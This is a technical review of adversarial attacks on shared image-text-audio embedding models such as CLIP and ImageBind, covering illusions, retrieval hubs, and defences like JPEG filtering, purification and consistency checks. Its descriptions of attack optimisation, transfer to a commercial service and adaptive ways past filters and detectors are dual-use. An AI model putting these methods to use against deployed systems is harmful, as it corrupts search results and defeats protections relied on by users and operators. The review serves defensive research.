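# Detecting and purifying cross-modal adversarial inputs before they enter a shared embedding space

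## How illusions and hubs work, and where a defence can intervene

A cross-modal adversarial input is an image, sound or other recording that an attacker has altered slightly so that a computer system matches it with unrelated material of another kind, usually text. People see or hear almost no difference, but a search engine may return an altered photograph of a dog to someone searching for a concert. The attack targets systems that turn every input into a list of numbers and then compare only those lists. Many search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots handle pictures and sound this way.

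### Encoders and the shared embedding space

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. This vector is the input's embedding. To compare two embeddings u and v, most systems compute the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

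The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built at OpenAI and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length, between 512 and 1,024 numbers depending on the version. The two encoders were trained together on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet, using a method called contrastive training. A batch of N images and N texts contains N true pairs and N² − N false ones, and each training step raises the cosine of the true pairs and lowers that of the false ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 true pairs, and therefore just over a billion false ones. This training produces a shared embedding space in which a picture of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" lie close together.

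Such a space allows zero-shot classification, which sorts images into categories without labelled training examples for them. The user embeds a short text for each category, embeds the image, and picks the category whose text embedding is nearest to the image's.

The training rewards a true pair for beating the false ones, and a high cosine earns nothing by itself. For an image embedding $q_i$, its own text $k_i$ and the other texts $k_j$ in the batch, all scaled to length 1, the loss is

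$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_i/\tau)}{\exp(q_i\cdot k_i/\tau)+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\tau)}$$

where τ, the temperature, sets how strongly differences count. Subtracting the same amount from every similarity leaves the loss unchanged. A small lead is enough: at the lowest temperature that Radford and colleagues allowed, 1/100, a lead of 0.2 in cosine makes the true text e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as probable as a given rival. The encoder therefore has little reason to push true pairs anywhere near a cosine of 1, and a lot of room remains above them.

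*ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to six kinds of input: images (including video), text, audio, depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. Each kind has its own encoder. The training data paired every other kind only with images, yet sounds and texts also came to lie near each other. On a test with 50 classes of sound, ImageBind picked the right text label for 66.9% of recordings. Its image and text encoders come unchanged from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, so ImageBind inherits any weakness in that image encoder.

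### The two attack objectives

A cross-modal illusion has one target. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, take an image x and any text y of the attacker's choice, and look for a change δ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \cos\big(\theta_{\text{image}}(x+\delta),\ \theta_{\text{text}}(y)\big)$$

where θ stands for the encoders. The perturbation bound ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so the common setting of 16/255 permits a shift of about 6% of the full range.

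An adversarial hub has many targets at once. It is an attack on search: the attacker adds an altered item to the gallery, the stored collection, and wants the search engine to return it for as many queries as possible. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, a study with the same first author, collect a sample Q of queries and compute the mean of their normalised embeddings. The altered item g + δ then has to approach that mean:

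$$c=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{\theta_{\text{text}}(q)}{\|\theta_{\text{text}}(q)\|},\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \cos\big(\theta_{\text{image}}(g+\delta),\ c\big)$$

An item's cosine similarity with c is proportional to its average cosine similarity with the queries in Q, so the attacker can raise that average by computing with c alone. The result is a universal hub if Q is a random sample of all queries, or a concept-specific hub if Q contains only queries about one concept, such as cars.

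Both attacks use projected gradient descent, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls the standard benchmark attack. At each step, the attacker computes how the objective responds to every pixel, shifts each pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that improves the objective, and clips the image back to within ε of the original. In these two studies, the attacker repeats this 7,500 times for the illusions and 1,000 times for the hubs.

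### Why the attacks succeed so easily

Alignment is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two inputs. Organic alignment, the alignment between inputs that belong together, is surprisingly weak. The table gives average alignments for ImageBind and for AudioCLIP, another encoder family for images, text and sound. Zhang and colleagues measured these averages on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The percentages are the share of images for which zero-shot classification chose the given text.

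| Image and text | ImageBind: cosine | ImageBind: text chosen | AudioCLIP: cosine | AudioCLIP: text chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image, true label | 0.288 | 67% | 0.145 | 27% |
| Unaltered image, attacker's target | 0.089 | 0% | 0.067 | 1% |
| Illusion, ε = 1/255 | 0.574 | 93% | 0.356 | 90% |
| Illusion, ε = 4/255 | 0.868 | 100% | 0.651 | 100% |
| Illusion, ε = 16/255 | 0.955 | 100% | 0.784 | 100% |

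In ImageBind, shifting each pixel by one brightness level is enough to make an illusion's cosine similarity to its false label twice that of ordinary photographs to their true labels. With a shift of 16 levels (16/255), it is more than three times as high as for ordinary photographs.

The attack also works at lower similarity. In another test, the attacker could only submit images to ImageBind and read the results, and stopped as soon as the classification was wrong. Those illusions had a mean cosine of 0.26 with their targets, slightly below organic alignment, but still received the target label in 98% of cases. This was enough because the target only has to be the nearest label, and random labels are far from the image. A detector that looks for suspiciously high similarity would miss these illusions.

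Audio and thermal images are hardly more robust. Changes bounded by 0.05 on the spectrogram, the picture of frequencies over time that ImageBind uses for audio, gave 100% success in sound classification. For thermal images, a bound of 8/255 was enough to swap "person" and "street" every time. The attacker also doesn't need to know what the embedding will be used for. Zhang and colleagues fed illusions to a program that generates images from ImageBind embeddings, and a classifier assigned 64% of the generated images to the attacker's target. When the program was given unaltered photographs, only 42% of the generated images matched the true label.

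Hubs exploit the same slack on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues tested them on MS COCO, with 5,000 images as the gallery and 25,000 captions as queries. One image, altered within 16/255 and fitted to only 100 captions, ranked first for about 21,000 of the 25,000. Vector spaces with hundreds of dimensions also tend to produce natural hubs, which are ordinary images that turn up for many unrelated queries. The strongest natural hub in this gallery ranked first for only 102 captions. Across 100 separately built hubs, the hub ranked first for an average of 85.1% of captions, which is its recall at 1 (R@1). A relevant image came first for 10.9% of captions, down from 48.4%. The relevant images mostly dropped one place, and their recall at 10 fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%.

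One point can be close to many texts because texts in ImageBind cluster together, with an average cosine of 0.219 between them. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine with their mean direction is roughly the square root of that number, 0.47, and the measured value for the captions was 0.454. True images reach only 0.311 with their captions, so an image in the middle of the text region can beat the correct answer for most queries. The hubs reached 0.392. Image-to-image search is harder to subvert because the correct answers come from the same crowded region as the queries. In a test on bird photographs with ImageBind, hubs ranked first for only 5.5% of queries, though they reached the top ten for 87.7%.

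Concept-specific hubs are harder to detect but rank first for fewer captions overall. Hubs aimed at a cluster of captions with similar meaning ranked first for 100% of the captions in that cluster and 8.6% of captions in general. Hubs aimed at captions containing one chosen word ranked first for 28.6% of those captions and 0.2% of captions in general.

Except in the test by submitted images, these figures assume the attacker has a copy of the encoder. An attacker without one can build the perturbation on a similar public model and hope it also works on the target. Illusions made on two OpenCLIP models fooled ImageBind in 100% of cases and AudioCLIP in 90%. Against Titan, Amazon's closed commercial embedding service, Zhang and colleagues combined this approach with about 18,000 queries per image and succeeded for 42% of images, at roughly a dollar per image. Hubs transfer less evenly. They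 ranked first for 76.9% of captions on ImageBind when the attacker's models included its OpenCLIP relative, but for 0.2% or fewer on the two models with a different architecture. This should reassure defenders only a little, because most systems in use are built on a handful of public encoders.

### Three places for a defence

The defender can change the raw input before the encoder receives it. An input transformation such as JPEG compression or blurring discards fine detail, while purification replaces the file with a version redrawn by a generative model. Either change is meant to destroy a finely tuned perturbation but leave the content recognisable. This defence is suited to attackers who tuned the perturbation to the encoder alone and don't know about the filter. An attacker who does know can treat the filter and encoder as a single function and optimise through both, as Zhang and colleagues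 did with JPEG compression. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe the usual methods in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. If a step such as rounding blocks the gradient, the attacker uses a smooth approximation of that step to compute the gradient. If the filter acts at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

A defence can intervene in the encoder by training it on adversarial inputs. This can make the encoder robust, meaning that its embeddings move little when the input changes by less than ε. This defence relies on no secret, so it allows for an attacker who knows all the weights. However, it assumes limits on the size and kind of change. The defender chooses these limits for training, and the encoder may not be robust to changes outside them.

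A defence can examine, correct or reject the finished embedding before the system stores it or acts on it. It might compare the embedding with those of slightly altered copies of the same file, or count how many typical queries lie unusually near a new gallery item. A check works as long as the attacker either does not know the test or cannot pass it while still achieving the goal. The second condition plausibly holds for universal hubs, which must lie near many typical queries to work. It is much less plausible for concept-specific hubs, which are far from most typical queries, and an illusion does not have an unusual number of queries near it at all. A search engine can check each gallery item once, on arrival, whereas a chatbot that receives images from strangers has to check every image while the user waits.

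### How to judge a defence

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that every defence come with a threat model stating what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. Following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, they assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep secret only information that is easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input.

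An oblivious attack ignores the defence. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to it an "absolute bare-minimum", and it is little evidence of how a defence will perform against later attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one made after the defender has fully specified the defence, in which the attacker uses that knowledge within the threat model. The difference matters most when a defence causes gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the weakness. Standard attacks then fail, and the defence looks strong until someone finds the same perturbations another way.

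Success rates under non-adaptive and adaptive attacks are therefore the first numbers to look for, and even the adaptive rate is only a lower bound on how often a defence can be beaten. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although almost all had passed adaptive tests by their own designers. When a tester runs several attacks, a fair success rate counts every input on which at least one attack succeeds. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the inputs, the combined rate is 100%, although each attack's own rate is 50%.

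A defence can also remove the attacker's label without restoring the correct one. If a dog image has been altered to match "concert", blurring it may make it match "carpet" instead. Recovery should therefore be measured separately, such as by the share of defended inputs that get their correct label back, or by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the defended input and its true caption. *Breaking the Illusion* (2025) reports both lower attack success and better cross-modal alignment for a defence that needs no further training.

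The remaining measures show how much a defence degrades normal service. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unattacked inputs with the defence switched on. It has little room to fall, because even with no defence and no attacker, ImageBind ranks a correct image first for fewer than half of the MS COCO captions. Detectors also raise false alarms. If a service receives a million uploads a day, a hundred of them hostile, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary files, it will hold back about 10,000 harmless uploads to catch at most a hundred hostile ones. Latency, the delay per input, grows with every extra pass through a network. A check that compares a file with six altered copies of itself needs seven runs of the encoder, while an undefended system needs one.

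## 2017–2022: What defences of image classifiers taught about adaptive attackers

Many defences for shared embedding spaces are based on earlier ones for image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of labels. Those earlier defences were meant to stop adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. From about 2016, researchers tried to filter out the alteration, redraw the image without it, or detect it and reject the image. Most of these defences did well in their designers' own tests but failed within a year or two, when other researchers who knew how they worked attacked them.

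### JPEG compression and other early filters

JPEG compression was an obvious candidate because it is fast, widely available and designed to discard detail that people don't notice. A JPEG encoder first converts the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. For each block, it computes 64 coefficients with the discrete cosine transform. Each coefficient measures the strength of one wave pattern, from an even tone to a fine checkerboard. The encoder then divides each coefficient c by a number s, the quantisation step, and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies by s again and reverses the transform, so the coefficient comes back as

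$$\hat c = s\cdot\mathrm{round}(c/s)$$

With a step of 16, a coefficient of 35 gives 35/16 = 2.19, which rounds to 2 and is multiplied back to 32. If an attacker raises the coefficient to 39, the quotient is 2.44 and the result is still 32, so rounding removes the change of 4. If the attacker raises it to 41, the quotient is 2.56, which rounds to 3 and is multiplied back to 48, so a change of 6 becomes a change of 16.

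Rounding therefore removes changes that stay on one side of a boundary and enlarges those that cross it. If coefficients were spread evenly, a change of 4 would vanish three times out of four and become 16 otherwise, leaving the average change the same. JPEG does better on photographs because most of their fine-detail coefficients lie near zero, and the nearest boundary is at 8. But an attacker who knows the step size can push coefficients across boundaries. For example, raising a coefficient from 39 to 41 raises its rounded value by 16. Brightening all 64 pixels of a block by one level raises the coefficient for its average brightness by 8, so even a perturbation bound of 2/255 allows that coefficient to shift by a full step.

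*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared JPEG with four other filters. Bit-depth reduction left each colour channel with 8 levels instead of 256. Cropping took 30 random pieces of the image, enlarged them and averaged the classifier's predictions for them. Total variance minimisation discarded a random half of the pixels and computed a smooth image that fitted the rest. Image quilting rebuilt the image from similar patches of 5 × 5 pixels, chosen from a million patches of clean photographs, so none of the attacker's pixels remained.

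Their classifier labelled 76% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, but without a filter, nearly every attack on it succeeded. It labelled 40–60% of the attacked images correctly with cropping, and 30–40% with total variance minimisation or quilting. When the classifier was retrained on filtered images, quilting stopped 80–90% of attacks built on the original classifier, but clean accuracy fell to 65–70% for the retrained networks with the three best filters. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that total variance minimisation also slows every prediction, because it solves a new optimisation problem for each image.

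In the harder of their two settings, Guo and colleagues gave the attacker the classifier's weights but no knowledge of the filter. They found JPEG and bit-depth reduction weak even against these oblivious attacks, but expected total variance minimisation and quilting to hold up against better-informed attackers, because both involve random choices and are hard to differentiate. Work on JPEG continued nonetheless, and *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes a version with quantisation steps optimised to remove perturbations, combined with retraining on the compressed images.

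Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi used simple filters to detect adversarial images, a method they called feature squeezing. The classifier processes both the original image and "squeezed" copies that are blurred or have fewer colour levels. If the outputs differ too much, the system rejects the image.

### Redrawing the image with a learned model

A fixed filter contains no model of normal images, so other researchers trained networks to learn one. MagNet, which Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen proposed in 2017, uses autoencoders, networks trained to compress clean images and rebuild them. It rejects images that an autoencoder rebuilds badly and passes rebuilt versions of the others to the classifier. Meng and Chen claimed that MagNet protects against attackers who know the classifier but not which autoencoder the system has drawn from a collection. The same year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner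 published a rebuttal whose title calls MagNet "not robust to adversarial examples". Because an autoencoder is differentiable, an attacker can often beat such a defence by computing gradients through the autoencoder and classifier together.

Defense-GAN (2018) is harder to differentiate. It relies on a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into an image and has learned to produce images like those in the training data. For each input x, the defence searches for the closest image that G can produce and classifies that one instead:

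$$z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|,\qquad \text{label}=f(G(z^*))$$

The search takes many steps of gradient descent from several random starting points. When the designers attacked the defence by running gradients back through this search, they fooled their most vulnerable model 30% of the time and their strongest less than 5%. PixelDefend, from the same year, similarly searches within the perturbation bound for the image to which a generative model assigns the highest probability. DiffPure later applied the same idea with diffusion models.

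### Gradient masking and how attackers get round it

Many of these results came from gradient masking. With JPEG, for example, raising a coefficient from 35 to 35.1 changes nothing because the decoded value remains 32. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the input, even though raising the coefficient by 6 would alter the output.

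*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* calls such gradients shattered and describes two other kinds of gradient masking. Randomised defences give a different gradient on each run. Defences that run a long inner search, such as Defense-GAN, give gradients that shrink towards zero or explode during backpropagation.

The remedy for shattered gradients is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Let g be the filter, f the quantity the attacker wants to raise, and h a smooth function close to g. The attacker runs the real filter when computing the output and uses the derivatives of h only when computing the gradient:

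$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx J_h(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Here J_h is the matrix of derivatives of h. A good filter leaves the image looking much the same, so the attacker can often use h(x) = x. J_h is then the identity matrix and drops out of the formula. If the approximate gradient for the JPEG coefficient of 35 points upwards, the attacker keeps raising the coefficient. The decoded value stays at 32 until the coefficient passes 40, then jumps to 48.

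Against random defences, the attacker uses Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If the defence draws a transformation t from a distribution T, the attacker optimises the average result over that distribution, whose gradient is the average of the individual gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

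One of the tested defences randomly resized each image and added a random border. Its designers had called an attack over many such choices "computationally impossible". An attack using expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though it counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten of ten trials.

The study covered nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed, without mathematical proof, that the defences resisted a fully informed attacker. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The table compares the designers' results with those of the adaptive attacks for five of the seven.

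| Defence | Test images | Accuracy under attack, as reported by the designers | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best filters of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding (each brightness value becomes a row of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 70% to over 95% | 55% |

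CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. Both are much easier than ImageNet, so Defense-GAN's 55% on digits does not show that it would protect photographs. Part of that figure also comes from a flaw in its search. The generator can produce adversarial examples, which a perfect search would return unchanged. The attackers found such images with 100% success, at about one and a half times the distortion needed to fool an undefended classifier. Defense-GAN's actual search altered these images slightly, so the attackers had to use BPDA instead.

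The two defences without masked gradients both trained the classifier on adversarial examples. The stronger was the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, from which today's robust encoders derive. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 8/255, and the new attacks did not overturn its designers' claims.

Gradient masking often leaves traces in attack results. Multi-step attacks should beat single-step attacks, and attacks that use gradients should beat those that don't. A larger perturbation bound should raise the success rate, and an attack with no bound should always succeed. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. A result that breaks any of these five rules suggests a poor attack. Researchers then began to treat passing all five checks as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test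 Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that the checks don't cover every case of masking. They focus on defences that inject random noise into the network.

### Ten detectors and an informed attacker

Because restoring the correct label was so hard, some researchers tried only to flag suspicious images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about them, because the attack was stronger than those in the original tests. One of the six, a network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

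An attacker with full knowledge evaded all ten. For several of them, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single function. Suppose the classifier gives a score Z(x)_i to each of N classes, and the detector gives a score D(x) that is positive when it flags the image. The merged function has one extra class, "adversarial":

$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z(x)_i & i\le N\\ \big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_j Z(x)_j & i=N+1\end{cases}$$

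As long as the largest class score is positive, the extra class scores highest exactly when the detector flags the image. An image that G assigns to the attacker's chosen class has therefore fooled both networks, and the attacker can find one with an ordinary attack on G. Against one detector that had caught 98% of oblivious attacks on MNIST, this attack succeeded every time and required only about 10% more distortion than an attack with no detector.

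Some detectors relied on quirks of the data. One used statistical components in which adversarial digits differed clearly from natural ones. The difference came from the edges of MNIST images, where natural images are almost always black and the attack had left faint traces, and it disappeared on CIFAR-10. Another defence blurred the image by averaging each 3 × 3 neighbourhood, which removed 80% of the weakest oblivious attacks. But the blur is one more layer at the front of the network, and an attacker who included it when computing the attack needed no extra distortion.

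The best of the ten detectors ran the network 30 times with random parts switched off and rejected images on which the answers varied. It caught 95% of oblivious attacks on CIFAR-10. The first adaptive attack used a merged function like the one above, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner then changed the objective so that many random versions of the network would all give the attacker's label, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took about five times as much distortion, which was still invisible. A designer who had stopped after the first attempt could have reported, in good faith, that the detector caught most adaptive attacks.

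### A strong detector implies a strong classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an adversarial example is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly when computing time is unlimited. Many people had assumed that detection must be easier.

Call a detector robust for an image x at distance ε if it gives x the correct label y, and either gives y to or rejects every altered image within ε of x. From this detector, one can build a classifier that never rejects anything. Suppose it receives an image x̂ that lies within ε/2 of x:

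1. If the detector accepts x̂, return the detector's label.
2. If not, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

The search can't come up empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any other accepted image x′ satisfies

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

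so the detector's guarantee covers x′ too, and the label must be y. A detector that is robust at 8/255 therefore yields a classifier that is equally robust at 4/255. The converse also holds, although the detector built that way may reject more clean images.

This gives a quick way to test whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Robust classification has long-standing benchmarks, so one can halve the detector's claimed distance and compare the implied classifier with the best known one. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any in existence. One had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Feature squeezing was among the 12, and its ImageNet results implied a classifier with at least 67%, compared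 with 54% for the best known. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees were much more consistent with the theorem. A provable classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and a provable detector reached 37% at 8/255.

This does not prove that any particular detector is broken. Nobody can reliably solve the optimisation problem in Step 2 for a large network, so the implied classifier may exist but be useless in practice. Tramèr argues that existing evidence ties robustness to the amount of training data, with little sign that more computation at inference would produce a breakthrough. The proof also requires a distance that obeys the inequality above, which the usual measure for stickers and other visible patches, the number of adjoining pixels they cover, does not. It applies to systems that assign labels, such as zero-shot classification with CLIP, but not to a check that only tests whether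 a gallery item is a hub.

### Checks for an adaptive evaluation

The methods that Tramèr and colleagues used to break thirteen defences in 2020 were already well known, but the designers had applied them badly in their own adaptive tests. Tramèr and colleagues advise against copying old attacks as templates, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. Automated testing has the same limitation. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely by hand. Their case studies nevertheless support seven checks:

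1. Attack the whole defence, including every filter. BPDA should replace only the steps that block the gradient, and the replacement has to be close to the real step.
2. Average over all the randomness at every step of the attack. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and fills in the gaps, kept an accuracy of 35% under BPDA alone. Averaging each gradient over 40 random deletions brought it down to 15%.
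3. Choose an objective that always brings the attack closer to success as it rises. One defence had a separate detector for each class, and its designers' attack tried to satisfy all the wrong-class detectors at once, although only the one for the predicted class mattered. Aiming at one class at a time cut accuracy from 30% to 11%, with 5% false alarms.
4. Against a detector, imitate ordinary inputs. The designers of one detector, which looked for unusual changes in the class scores under random noise, claimed to catch 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues copied the scores of an unaltered image from another class, averaged over the noise, and the detector caught none. For a detector that inspects embeddings, the natural counterpart is to copy the embedding of an ordinary item.
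5. Try methods that don't depend on the exact gradient at one point. One network had deliberately jagged outputs, and its designers reported 50% accuracy after adversarial training. Averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image reduced this to 0.16%. Attacks borrowed from a similar model are a poor substitute, since even the best usually succeed less than half the time.
6. Continue until more effort stops helping. For the defence with a detector per class, doubling the number of steps and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, a good sign that the attack had found most of what there was to find.
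7. Test the parts separately. ME-Net combined with adversarial training ended at 32%, while adversarial training alone gave over 40%.

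## 2023–2024: JPEG compression and consistency checks tested against illusions

Zhang and colleagues ended their study of cross-modal illusions by testing two defences that need little computation, both developed by earlier researchers for image classifiers. JPEG compression is meant to destroy the perturbation before the image reaches the encoder. A consistency check compares the image's embedding with those of slightly altered copies and flags the image if the embeddings differ too much. Both defences worked against ordinary illusions. Zhang and colleagues then built illusions that survive JPEG compression, and concluded that these defeat both defences. Their figures support this for JPEG compression, but suggest that the consistency check would still catch many of the new illusions.

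### JPEG compression as a filter

The tests used 100 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen label as the attacker's target, and a perturbation bound of 16/255. For the JPEG test, Zhang and colleagues ran the attack for 200 steps instead of 7,500 to keep the perturbation from fitting the encoder too closely. All of these illusions reached their targets on both ImageBind and AudioCLIP, but after JPEG compression only 5% did on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP.

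For the adaptive attack, Zhang and colleagues optimised through the compressor and the encoder together, using Richard Shin and Dawn Song's 2017 smooth approximation of JPEG. The table shows how often each kind of illusion received the attacker's label and its average cosine similarity with that label.

| Illusion | JPEG before encoding | ImageBind: success | ImageBind: cosine | AudioCLIP: success | AudioCLIP: cosine |
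|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 100% | 0.768 | 100% | 0.505 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 5% | 0.172 | 27% | 0.072 |
| JPEG-resistant | No | 72% | 0.362 | 98% | 0.235 |
| JPEG-resistant | Yes | 88% | 0.397 | 94% | 0.208 |

A defender would gain little by compressing only some images at random, because the JPEG-resistant illusions succeed at least 72% of the time whether or not they are compressed. The illusions also take little computing time to make. In their replication instructions, Zhang and colleagues put the whole JPEG test at about one hour, or roughly 18 seconds for each of the 200 illusions. They don't report whether more than 200 steps would have raised the success rate, so 88% and 94% are lower bounds.

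An attacker who can only submit images and read the results might not need to know about the filter, because the attack searches for changes that improve the final result, which already reflects the filter's effect. The study did not test such an attack on illusions, and JPEG's rounding would probably increase the number of queries required.

JPEG compression does weaken illusions, even those built to resist it. On ImageBind, the JPEG-resistant illusions reached a cosine of about 0.40 behind the filter, roughly half the 0.77 of ordinary illusions without it. This is still well above the organic alignment of 0.29 and more than enough for classification or search. The loss matters more when generating pictures from the embedding. In the query-only attack on ImageBind, illusions with an average cosine of 0.26 almost always fooled the classification, but none of the pictures generated from them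 showed the target. When Zhang and colleagues continued to 100,000 queries per image, the cosine rose to 0.37 and 38% of the generated pictures showed the target. JPEG-resistant illusions, with a similar cosine, might do about as well, while the strongest ordinary illusions reached 64%.

The results for AudioCLIP also show why average similarity is a poor measure of safety. After compression, ordinary illusions had an average cosine similarity of 0.072 with their targets, barely above the 0.067 of untouched photographs. Yet 27% of the illusions received the target label, compared with 1% of the photographs. Compression may have left the illusions far from their true labels too, so that a small increase in similarity to the target was enough to change the label.

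Zhang and colleagues do not report clean accuracy with JPEG compression or the share of illusions that regained their true label. Compression probably reduces clean accuracy somewhat, because a clean photograph and its compressed copy had an average cosine similarity of only 0.88 on ImageBind, and the correct label often scores only slightly higher than its rivals.

Zhang and colleagues also discuss Defense-GAN, adversarial training and certified robustness, but do not test them. They object that Defense-GAN's generator would have to reproduce every feature that any later task might need. They expect adversarial training of the encoder to lower accuracy on later tasks significantly, because training data are sparse and some kinds of input are never paired directly. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that two inputs less than δ apart have embeddings less than γ apart. Zhang and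 colleagues argue that no value of δ is right. They show a change of more than 0.3 of the brightness range that leaves a picture looking much the same, and a change of less than 0.3 that turns it into a different picture. An encoder that ignored every change as large as the first would also confuse the second picture with the original. This is a good argument against guarantees with a very large δ. But a guarantee with a δ of 16/255 and a small γ would rule out every image illusion in the two JPEG tests, and 16/255 is only 0.063, about a fifth of the size in their example.

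### Comparing an image with altered copies

A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when someone flips or blurs it, so its embedding should stay roughly where it was. The perturbation in an illusion is tuned to exact pixel values in exact positions. Moving or smoothing the pixels spoils the tuning, and the embedding falls back from the target. To use this difference, the defender makes K altered copies T₁(x), …, T_K(x) of the input x, encodes them all and computes the average similarity:

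$$S(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(\theta(x),\theta(T_k(x))\big)$$

The system flags the image if S(x) is below a threshold τ. The defender can set τ using only clean images.

Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity for six kinds of alteration. The table gives the averages over the 100 images, with standard deviations.

| Alteration | ImageBind: clean | ImageBind: ordinary illusion | ImageBind: JPEG-resistant | AudioCLIP: clean | AudioCLIP: ordinary illusion | AudioCLIP: JPEG-resistant |
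|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.878 ± 0.04 | 0.226 ± 0.07 | 0.730 ± 0.08 | 0.851 ± 0.06 | 0.215 ± 0.08 | 0.620 ± 0.09 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.749 ± 0.09 | 0.211 ± 0.07 | 0.645 ± 0.09 | 0.807 ± 0.08 | 0.207 ± 0.07 | 0.564 ± 0.09 |
| Rotation, shift or scaling | 0.870 ± 0.06 | 0.256 ± 0.10 | 0.743 ± 0.09 | 0.876 ± 0.06 | 0.212 ± 0.11 | 0.618 ± 0.10 |
| Colour change | 0.890 ± 0.07 | 0.499 ± 0.19 | 0.825 ± 0.10 | 0.920 ± 0.05 | 0.425 ± 0.19 | 0.749 ± 0.12 |
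| Horizontal flip | 0.971 ± 0.05 | 0.401 ± 0.09 | 0.867 ± 0.07 | 0.969 ± 0.02 | 0.295 ± 0.07 | 0.707 ± 0.07 |
| Change of perspective | 0.938 ± 0.07 | 0.644 ± 0.38 | 0.874 ± 0.15 | 0.940 ± 0.07 | 0.616 ± 0.41 | 0.811 ± 0.21 |
| Average | 0.883 | 0.373 | 0.781 | 0.894 | 0.328 | 0.678 |

Ordinary illusions are easy to tell apart from clean images. On ImageBind, illusions had an average similarity of 0.37 to their altered copies, against 0.88 for clean photographs. Perspective changes seem to be an exception, possibly because about half the copies were left unchanged, with a similarity of 1, while the rest fell to about 0.3. That mixture would fit the large spread of 0.38, and a common image-processing library skips this alteration half the time by default.

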